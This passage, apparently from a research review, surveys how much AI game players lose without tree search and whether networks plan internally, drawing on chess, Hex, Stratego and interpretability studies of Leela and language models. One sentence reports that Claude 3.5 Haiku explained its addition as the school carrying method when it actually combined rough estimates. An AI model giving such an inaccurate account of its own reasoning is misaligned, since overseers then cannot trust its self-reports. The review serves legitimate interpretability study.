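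T82 is also a good test of how well ratings agree between studies. Its policy scored 2292 in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues and 2268 in that of Sandmann and colleagues, which used the same network as its fixed point. Its Lichess blitz rating, however, was 2224 in the first study and 2099 in the second. Sandmann and colleagues chose their first five moves more randomly, which may have lowered the rating somewhat.

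### Searchless chess in 2026

Since AlphaZero, most progress in play without search has come from better network designs. In a convolutional network, information about a piece in one corner needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner. Leela's transformers treat each of the 64 squares as a separate input and connect any two directly. They also learn to link squares according to how pieces move, so a bishop's square has strong links along its diagonals. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* puts the policy of BT4 (February 2024) 270 points above that of T78 (December 2021), the project's strongest convolutional network. BT4 also uses 39% less computation per position. Over those 26 months, design changes gained about half as many points as Leela loses when it plays without search.

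*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) rated its version of this design at 2347 when it chose moves by policy and 2385 when it chose them by value. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested Leela-CF, a successor with 191 million weights, against a convolutional network of the same size and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. It fixed the Ruoss transformer's rating at its earlier value of 2299.

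| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy only | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, value only | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Convolutional Leela, policy only | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Convolutional Leela, value only | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |

The operation counts for value play cautiously assume 20 legal moves per position. Even so, Leela-CF scores 75 points more than the older transformer in a single pass, with one fifty-sixth of the computation. Each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points, so Leela-CF is ahead by an uncertain amount. A one-move comparison raises Leela-CF's rating by another 92 points and takes 20 times as much computation.

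The older transformer has a rating of 2299 in both tournaments, so these ratings are roughly comparable with those from 2024. On that basis, Leela-CF is 484 points below T82 with 400 simulations when it chooses moves by policy, and 392 below when it chooses moves by value. The best searchless player in the 2026 comparison would therefore score only about 10% against an older Leela network with a modest search.

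Monroe and colleagues also tested the two Leela networks with search switched on, in three matches of 2,000 games. Leela-CF won by 105 to 112 points, compared with a lead without search of 278 points for policy play and 298 for value play. Search seems to compensate for some of the weaker network's flaws, so a ban on search would weaken the better network less. The comparison of AlphaZero and Leela suggests the same. However, draws exaggerate the effect, because about half of the games with search were drawn, and the matches used different openings from the searchless tournament.

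In some positions, a single pass does better than a very large search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still gave its own side an advantage that normally means a win more than 99% of the time. Its score stayed high for over 100 moves, and the game was drawn. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and estimated a 76% chance of a draw. Search does badly here because it can't look far enough ahead to prove that the fortress holds, while the pattern is easy to recognize. The same network also chose all four moves of a famous king march by the grandmaster Nigel Short, with one pass per move. Monroe and Chalmers picked these examples to illustrate the network's style, so the examples don't show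 how often such positions occur.

Competitive engines combine strong neural networks with tree search. Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout tournament and won two other large events, using tree search in all three.

### An exchange rate from Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training would replace a missing search in Hex, which can't be read from Elo gaps. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The game suits this measurement because it gets harder as the board gets larger, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which sets a fixed maximum for the rating scale.

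Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions of them. During training, the networks chose every move using a search tree of 64 nodes, where each node is a position the network evaluates. Jones then tested the 9×9 versions with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. A one-node tree contains only the current position, so the network chooses its move without evaluating any later position.

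The trade-off turned out to be regular. Ten times as much training compute made up for about fifteen times less test-time compute, meaning computation spent during play, and this held all the way down to a single node. To cut test-time compute by a factor k without losing strength, a developer must therefore multiply training compute by

10^(log k / log 15).

Cutting search from 64 nodes to 1 with a network of the same size gives k = 64. Reaching the same strength then takes 10^(1.806/1.176), or about 10^1.54, which is about 34 times as much training compute. If training compute grows threefold every year, a developer barred from using search reaches that strength 3.2 years later. At 50% growth a year, the delay is 8.7 years.

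In the same paper, each tenfold increase in training compute raised playing strength by about 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect. The 34-fold increase needed to do without search therefore corresponds to about 770 points, on a board where about 2,000 points separate random play from perfect play. Perfect play also took seven times as much training compute for each step up in board size, so a 34-fold increase would be enough for perfect play on a board almost two sizes larger.

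The extra training is done only once, however, while search uses computation on every move. Over enough games, the extra training can therefore take less total compute than search. The saving is smaller if the developer spends the extra training compute on a larger network, because each pass then takes more computation.

Jones had expected training compute to be a much poorer substitute for search, which also follows from Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favour search. The small amount of extra training needed to replace search suggests that Hex positions have enough in common for what a network learns from one to apply to many others.

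Whether training compute can replace search at the same rate outside Hex is unknown. At that rate, replacing the 400 simulations used in the chess tournament would take about 160 times as much training compute, but nobody has run that experiment. The best networks play 9×9 Hex perfectly, so training can eventually match any amount of search on that board. Chess networks are far from perfect play, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the remaining gap to Stockfish. Jones's networks also trained throughout on games played with 64-node search, so the factor of 34 applies only to removing search during play, not during training.

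## Game agents trained with and without search

The engines in the last section played weaker chess with search switched off, but they had all been trained using search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformer on Stockfish's scores, and Leela-CF learned to predict how often Leela's tree search had visited each move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, note that all the strong networks of this kind learned by imitating a slower and stronger teacher. If a ban on search also covered training, its effect on capability would depend on how well networks can learn without such a teacher.

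### How search trains the network

AlphaZero starts with random weights and sees no human games. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small version of its training loop:

1. Play. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a tree search before every move. It adds some noise to the policy network's probabilities so that the games differ.
2. Record. For each position, it stores the share of the search's visits that went to each move. When the game ends, it adds the result.
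3. Train. The network's weights change so that its policy output moves towards the visit shares and its value output towards the result.
4. Repeat. The improved network guides the next searches, which therefore find better moves.

If π is the list of visit shares, z the result, and p and v the network's two outputs, training mainly minimizes

−Σ π(a) log p(a) − Σ z(k) log v(k),

where a runs over the legal moves and k over win, draw and loss.

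In the earlier puzzle, the policy network gives the winning knight move a probability of 3%. If a search of 800 simulations finds the mate and uses 640 of them on the knight move, the training target for that move is 80%. After enough such examples, the network gives the move a high probability before any search in similar positions, and the next search can look further ahead.

Producing these targets takes a lot of computation. Braun's run lasted two and a half days on eight graphics processors and used about 100 billion simulations, or roughly 120 for each time the network was trained on a position. The resulting network was rated 1,658 on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move.

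In this loop, search produces a better policy for the network to copy, but other methods can do this too. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) treats tree search as one of several "policy improvement operators". Another is the policy gradient, which samples moves from the network, raises the probability of those that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. Oren and colleagues also prove that making the best possible update on a limited set of situations is equivalent to solving a smaller decision problem, which is a planning task. But by their definition, training repeatedly on stored experience can count as planning with an implicit model. The theorem thus gives a reason to expect planning to help training, but doesn't show that the planning must be tree search.

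### Removing planning from training and from play

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment and runs its tree search inside that model. MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues removed these uses separately to measure how much each contributes.

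The eight tasks were two Atari games (Hero and Ms. Pacman), a simplified Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies. Scores are scaled so that a random network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. The table shows the scores of agents that used search during training but only the policy network in the final test.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for actions only | Search for both |
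|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (stand) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Another version, which looked only one step ahead when computing its targets and used no search to choose actions, had a median score of 46.7. Removing search only in the final test lowered the median score by about 10 points, while also removing deeper search from training lowered it by 53. By this measure, a ban that covers training reduces performance more than five times as much as a ban on use alone.

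The effect of search varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the agent learned nothing unless search supplied its training targets. In Hero and Minipacman, agents tested without search did about as well as full MuZero. Only Acrobot and Go depended heavily on search in the final test. The Go agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, when it used search and 40% when it played from its policy alone.

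Searching two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go, and in many tasks too many simulations made the trained policy worse. Training on search results may therefore require less computation than AlphaZero's hundreds of simulations per move.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps an agent in unfamiliar situations, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument about varied environments would suggest. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Even searching with a perfect simulator improved the agents' performance only somewhat, and it stayed well below that of agents trained on the new type of maze. The search relied on the policy and value networks to select and evaluate moves, and those networks had not generalized. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search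 that ignored the policy, performance collapsed. An external search of this type depends on good heuristics, so it can't replace them.

### Improving a search-trained network without search

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a network's searchless play by having it play itself without search. They started from the released Leela network that Monroe and colleagues had rated at 2374. They gave two reasons why imitating a search might be poor preparation for playing without one. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search afterwards. The training games also came from a stronger player that used search, so they contain different positions from those the network reaches by itself.

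The training method is a policy gradient. The network samples a move, and its value output scores the position before and after. If the position improved by more than expected, the move becomes more likely. A penalty discourages the network from dropping moves that the original Leela network rated as promising. Training took 2,000 steps with 1,024 positions each.

Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Playing strength barely changed, with a gain of about 12 Elo points (±8) for the version that best balanced the two and 17 for a variant with slightly lower puzzle accuracy. Miłosz and colleagues warn that the largest gain is partly the result of picking the best of many runs. Puzzle accuracy also does not reliably indicate playing strength, since the same network trained directly on puzzle solutions solved 96.8% but lost 258 Elo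 points.

The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions. The new training corrected about 41% of these errors where the network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where the probability was below 5%. A policy gradient learns only from moves that the network samples, so it mostly promotes moves that the network already ranked near the top. This training would not have found the knight move, which had a probability of 3%, while a tree search can find such a move and turn it into a training target.

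This run was short and cautious, and a longer one might recover more. It also gives little evidence of how much capability a ban on search in training would remove, because the network had learned nearly everything from Leela's earlier searches.

### Learning board games from scratch without search

Hamrick and colleagues' one-step agent was MuZero with most of its planning removed, so its low score may partly reflect an algorithm designed for search. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method designed to do without it. Their agent, KLENT, starts from random weights. In one pass, its network outputs both a policy π and an estimate Q of the final result after each move, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. During training, it chooses moves from an adjusted policy

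π′(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + β log π(a))/(α + β)),

and the network then learns to imitate π′. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and a larger α spreads probability over more moves. Ota and colleagues used α = 0.03 and β = 0.1.

Suppose there are only two moves, and the network gives the knight move a probability of 3% and the other 97%. If it correctly estimates Q as 1 for the knight move and 0 for the other, the knight move's probability rises to 99%. If it fails to detect the mate and estimates both at 0, the probability rises only to 6%. KLENT can thus correct a policy as sharply as a search does, but only once its Q estimates are right. It has to learn those estimates from the results of games, whereas AlphaZero can find the mate by searching ahead.

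Ota and colleagues compared KLENT with AlphaZero and Gumbel AlphaZero, a version that needs fewer simulations, on five games: Animal Shogi, a 5×5 form of chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. They counted how often each method called the game simulator and tested all the agents without search. KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents after 75 million simulator calls, while Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million.

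KLENT's networks also worked well with search. After equal training budgets, Ota and colleagues gave all three agents a tree search of 800 simulations per move. KLENT won 77% of its games on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero. Its lead over Gumbel AlphaZero was largest in Hex (98% to 47%) and 9×9 Go (89% to 37%), where a search has many options to cover because players have about 91 and 42 legal moves on average. The two agents were close in Animal Shogi, where players have about 8.

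These results suggest that much of the 53-point loss in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment came from an unsuitable algorithm. They don't show that search in training is unnecessary at the highest level of play. Most of the networks were small, and in full-sized Go, KLENT learned only about as efficiently as AlphaZero. Ota and colleagues say that search-based training might still perform better with thousands of processors. Nobody has trained a chess or Go network to the level of Leela or AlphaGo Zero without using search at some stage of its development.

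### Real-time games

In some other games, agents reached expert level with no explicit search in training or play. The best known are AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level after learning from human games and then playing in a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the league as containing main agents and "exploiters", which trained against other agents in the pool. OpenAI Five reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. It trained with a policy gradient against a pool of its past versions, with hand-designed rewards for intermediate goals.

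Straka and colleagues tested whether a simpler training method would work for Generals.io, an online game in which two armies expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only the cells next to their own territory, and both move simultaneously every half second. The agent learned only from wins and losses, playing solely against its current version in games that typically lasted about 730 turns.

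At first, this signal was too rare to learn from, because a random player almost never finds the enemy base. Straka and colleagues therefore started with bases 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in stages. This dealt with the problem that a policy gradient can't reinforce actions the agent never tries, which also limited the Leela experiment.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent was first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 13–0 against Human.exe, a hand-written program that works through about thirty types of plan each turn. Human.exe has no learned network to guide it, so those games don't isolate the effect of search.

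The agent's network is a seven-layer transformer with 15 million weights, small enough to run on a laptop's processor. It keeps no hidden state between moves. Instead, its input includes facts such as the location of the enemy base once seen, and a record of the opponent's army and territory over the last 512 turns. The agent would therefore comply with the bans on external search, written reasoning and recurrence. It might still break the fourth restriction, because nobody has tested whether the network looks ahead within a pass.

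### Hidden information in poker and Stratego

Search was central to the leading poker programs, including DeepStack and Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Searching in poker is harder than in chess because the value of a move depends on how the player would have acted with other cards. A large bet with a weak hand works only if the player also bets large with strong hands, since otherwise the opponent will always call. A program therefore has to find a consistent strategy for all the hands it might hold, not just the one it has.

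*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the methods used in poker rewrite the game in terms of what both players know. This takes more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, whereas in the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways.

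DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it learned entirely from self-play and reached the level of human experts. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon, but Sokota and colleagues say that most of the strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training used 5.5 billion games and would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

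Sokota and colleagues' own agent, Ataraxos, was the first to beat the best humans. It trained without search on about 160 million games, for less than $8,000, but it searches when it plays. Before each move, a separate network generates many guesses at the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, Ataraxos plays on from these guesses for up to 40 moves, using its own network for both sides, and averages the value of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its policy towards the moves with higher averages and samples its move from the adjusted policy. Against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

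Search accounts for only part of the improvement over DeepNash. Ataraxos was rated 2218 with search and 2095 without, a gap of 123 points, which gives the version with search an expected score of 67% against the version without. The Elo formula implies that its 85% score against Niemeijer would have fallen to about 74% without search. This estimate is rough because Elo works less well in games where good players must randomize.

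In Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces per side, the Ataraxos network played without search and won 50-game matches against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. It scored 55% against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, counting draws as half. With search, it scored 67% in a second match, although Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study its style. Better training was therefore enough for superhuman play in Barrage without search, so DeepNash's losses to top players are weak evidence that Stratego requires search.

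Search can also weaken an agent when information is hidden. Ataraxos limits how far the result of its search can move from its original policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed this limit, the rating fell to 1733, which is 362 points below the network without search. The search had found moves that worked well against Ataraxos's own policy but poorly against other opponents.

### Which games make search hard to replace

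The case for search is strongest in long tactical sequences. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and one exact reply several moves later can reverse the value of a move. A search can check for that reply, while a network has to infer it from similar positions. Agents also lose the most strength in these games when search is switched off. KLENT's results in Go suggest that training might eventually do without search, though play at the highest level would probably still suffer.

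Hidden information reduces how much search improves play for a given amount of computing. Ataraxos needed about 300 times as much computing time per move to gain its 123 points from search, and it had to guess the hidden pieces before searching. A player in such a game must also randomize and bluff, so it needs good habits across many situations more than one exact line of play, and a network can learn those habits in advance. Search succeeds in poker, so hidden information favours searchless play mainly when there are too many hidden possibilities to enumerate.

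Fast play limits how much an agent can search, but even a short search can help. In its fastest tested setting, Ataraxos searched for 0.26 seconds per move on a data-centre processor and still gained 74 points. A search that fast would fit into the half-second turns of Generals.io, at least on similar hardware, but nobody has reported adding one to Straka and colleagues' agent.

Human opponents are also a weak test of searchless agents in real-time games, because people have no time to calculate in them either. Beating the best humans shows that an agent can be very capable without search, but measuring how much capability a ban on search would remove requires playing that agent against an equally well-trained one that can search.

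## Look-ahead found inside networks that run no search

Switching off a search program doesn't remove any look-ahead that the network learned in training. Leela's T82 network lost 566 Elo points without tree search, but that figure measures only the effect of the first restriction. Any further loss from the fourth restriction would come out of the remaining 2292 points, and the ratings don't show how large it would be. It could be large if the network plans inside its layers, but there would be none if the network relies only on stored heuristics.

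Leela's networks learn from the results of tree search, so training rewards them for reaching a search's conclusion in a single pass. A developer who gives up the external search program and trains the network harder to compensate may therefore end up with more look-ahead inside the network. Researchers have to examine the network's activations to find out whether that look-ahead is there.

### Future moves in Leela's network

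Leela's transformer scores each move at the end of a forward pass, using only its activations for the piece's starting and destination squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on those moves' destination squares. If the network looks ahead in the earlier knight puzzle, its activations on h4, where the rook gives mate, should affect how it rates the knight's move to g6.

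They tested this with activation patching:

1. Run the network on the real position.
2. Make one small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works, and run the network again.
3. Repeat the first run, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall.

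A large fall in the log odds means that later layers rely on the information stored at the patched square. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's next move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%. In the knight puzzle, patching had the largest effect at the altered square in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the last layers.

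Information about the later move therefore has to travel to the landing square of the first move. One attention head, L12H12, carries much of this information. It has 4,096 links between pairs of squares, and in 30% of puzzles the strongest link carried information from the later move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting that single link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

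Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the links out of the later move's landing square, but only in heads for the piece that would land there. The network could still represent the move but had more trouble working out its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads of other pieces had little effect.

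Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a fact from the network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe predicted the landing square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights. The paper calls this two turns ahead because it counts the opponent's reply as a turn. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the patching and cutting experiments are stronger evidence.

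### Which positions the evidence covers

These results come from a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles (2.5%). They discarded a puzzle if a tiny Leela network with 390,000 weights gave any of the player's correct moves more than a 10% chance, or if the full network gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. The remaining puzzles were hard and had one forced line, which Leela finds.

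The 92% doesn't apply to ordinary positions, because without a forced line there is no single next move to predict. The tiny network could also find many of the discarded moves, which suggests that simple heuristics are often enough. The experiments measure effects on single moves in selected puzzles, so they don't show how much Elo a network would lose under the fourth restriction.

The filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. When the reply lands elsewhere, the effects were weaker and the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other links. Part of what Jenner and colleagues found may therefore be a mechanism for handling sacrifices.

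### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the same network and reports look-ahead over a longer range, up to seven moves. This again counts both sides' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. The signal weakens with distance. Patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, but a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

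Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move lands elsewhere. It responds to this pattern whether it occurs early or late in a line, so the network reuses one mechanism at several distances. When three successive moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 is also more active when the line ends in checkmate, while head L12H17 does more in other long lines.

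To test whether Leela represents alternative lines of play, as a search would need to, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the activations on the square of the player's second move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information along each line separately.

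This is what one would expect from a network that weighs the consequences of both moves, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%. Reducing support for one of two favourites therefore raises the other's share, whether or not the network compares them earlier in its computation.

### Correct solutions that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether look-ahead decides the move. They read a policy from every layer of T82 by cancelling the contributions of later layers and passing the result to the network's output. When used as a chess engine, the policy from layer 11 had a rating of 1117, compared with 2268 for the full network. Most of the playing strength appears just after information about later moves reaches the first move's square. This timing doesn't prove that look-ahead is responsible, because training prepares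 only the last layer's activations for the output.

In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, which gave 23,601 solved puzzles in the same data. The evidence for look-ahead was similar in both groups but somewhat weaker in the forgotten puzzles, where a probe decoded the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

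About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had biased the network toward safe moves. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduces the weight the network gives to limiting the opponent's threats. With this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved.

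With the shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift must do more than reveal solutions the network had already found. It makes the network more likely to choose bold moves, which are often right in puzzles.

The training objective did not cause the errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave 93% of its visits to the correct move on average, so training on those positions would have taught the network to play that move. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where it usually helps.

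Under the fourth restriction, removing look-ahead weakens play only where look-ahead determines the move, so finding look-ahead in a network doesn't show that the network depends on it. An inspector also couldn't confirm from play alone that a network has no look-ahead, because a network can compute the right line and still play a different move.

### Rival moves in BT4

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines the newer BT4 network in more detail. It approximates each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". It then switches off features one at a time to find those that most affect each candidate move.

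The two most likely moves in a position shared an average of only 7% of their 100 most influential features. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.4% when it had no clear preference. Features supporting one move also affected other features supporting that move far more than features supporting its rival. The paper calls this parallel reasoning. However, Leela's output layer computes each move's score from the move's starting and destination squares, which would encourage separate features even in a network that rated every move by pattern recognition alone.

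One of its examples favours that simpler explanation. White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. The network does use relevant facts. When the researchers copied the feature for a defending enemy rook to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. But when they removed White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, that probability rose to 91.7%. A search one move deep would have found the mate with or without the pawn. The network seems instead to have added up cues for and against each move, and one misleading cue was enough to change the result.

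### Planned rhymes in language models

Language models also prepare for words they have not yet written. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When the model wrote a rhyming poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to end the line with "habit" and to change the words before it. Adding a feature for "green" produced lines ending in "green", but only when the researchers added it at the line break. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

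Lindsey and colleagues report selected successes. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts. Because the method analyzes a simplified copy of the model, they checked the results by changing activations in the original.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme and over first lines with another, and added the difference to the activations at a single word or line break. The next line then tended to end in the second rhyme.

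To check whether the middle of the line prepared for its ending, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to supply that word again. With no rhyme left to match, all the models still produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. On simple questions, using the same method to steer a model from an answer like "eye" towards "heart" also changed the earlier "an" to "a".

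The model forms such a plan in the pass at the end of the first line, and later passes read it through attention. In Gemma 2 9B, copying the steered activations of two attention heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. The fourth restriction would forbid this too, so it would apply to ordinary writing by models as small as 1 billion weights. These experiments show that a target word shapes the words before it, but not that the model scores "rabbit" against "habit" and chooses the better one.

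### Short horizons in written reasoning

Planning a proof is harder than planning a rhyme. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans in the activations of models writing a chain of thought. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight model that they had trained on the test tasks. Across 12 kinds of task, they trained probes on the activations at each word to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens (words or parts of words) and the total length of the reasoning.

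In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. With one to three digits left to count, the probe's accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, which is chance, and it rose to 97% right after the last digit. When the model had to decide whether two points in a network are connected, the answer likewise became readable only after the chain had followed a complete path.

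Probes for upcoming words were also less accurate the further ahead they predicted. In the specially trained model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time only up to about two tokens ahead. Predictions of how long the reasoning would be were unreliable, except where that length followed from the length of the input.

On general-knowledge questions, the first few words of the chain of thought already contained a hint of the answer. But a probe reading this hint did worse on almost all tasks than the model did when it answered directly. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the hint as a rough impression from pattern matching that the model forms without working out a route to the answer.

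The evidence on rhymes is compatible with this. At the end of a line of verse, the model already has everything it needs to choose a rhyme, whereas a count of digits depends on many consecutive steps, which the chain carries out one by one. The counting task also leaves nothing to plan, since there is only one sensible next step. It tests how far ahead the model computes, and a model that computes only a short way ahead on this task might still plan where it has a real choice. A probe can also miss information stored in a form it can't read.

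### Search or learned patterns

Researchers who see planning in these networks rely mainly on interventions. Changing the representation of a later move or word changes the present choice in the predicted direction. The effects also run in a sensible order, from the consequences of a later move back to that move and then to the first. Cruz adds evidence that a network considers several lines of play, and Maar and colleagues describe planning as a general mechanism in language models.

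These measurements have another possible explanation. Training positions contain many sacrifices followed by checkmate. A network that learned this pattern would need to detect the square of the coming mate and pass that information to the square of the sacrifice. It would then represent the likely continuation without generating alternatives or ranking them by an objective. L12H12 fits this account well, since it responds to a particular arrangement of squares and works best near checkmate. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

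Addition shows how convincing such a substitute can be. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another encodes the memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they yield 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one instead of this combination of rough estimates and memorized facts.

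Maar and colleagues also cite a more general objection from Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who argue that a system spending constant time on each word can't be doing principled reasoning by itself. The theorems on circuit depth suggest that this time limit rules out long serial searches but not short parallel ones.

### An experiment that could separate them

The two accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar positions. A search that applies the rules of movement can find a new kind of winning line, while a stored pattern helps only where it applies. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran the behavioural half of a test of these predictions. They trained a 270-million-weight network to copy Stockfish's best moves in ordinary chess, after removing positions that can arise only when pawns promote,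 such as those with three white queens.

The network found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles of the kind removed from training, compared with 58.8% of familiar ones. It then played tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish in three forms of chess, including Chess960 and Horde. Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. The Horde opponents came from Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports such variants.

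| Game | Place among six players | Elo relative to Stockfish level 2 | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | +115 | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 5th | −124 | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | −360 | 1178 |

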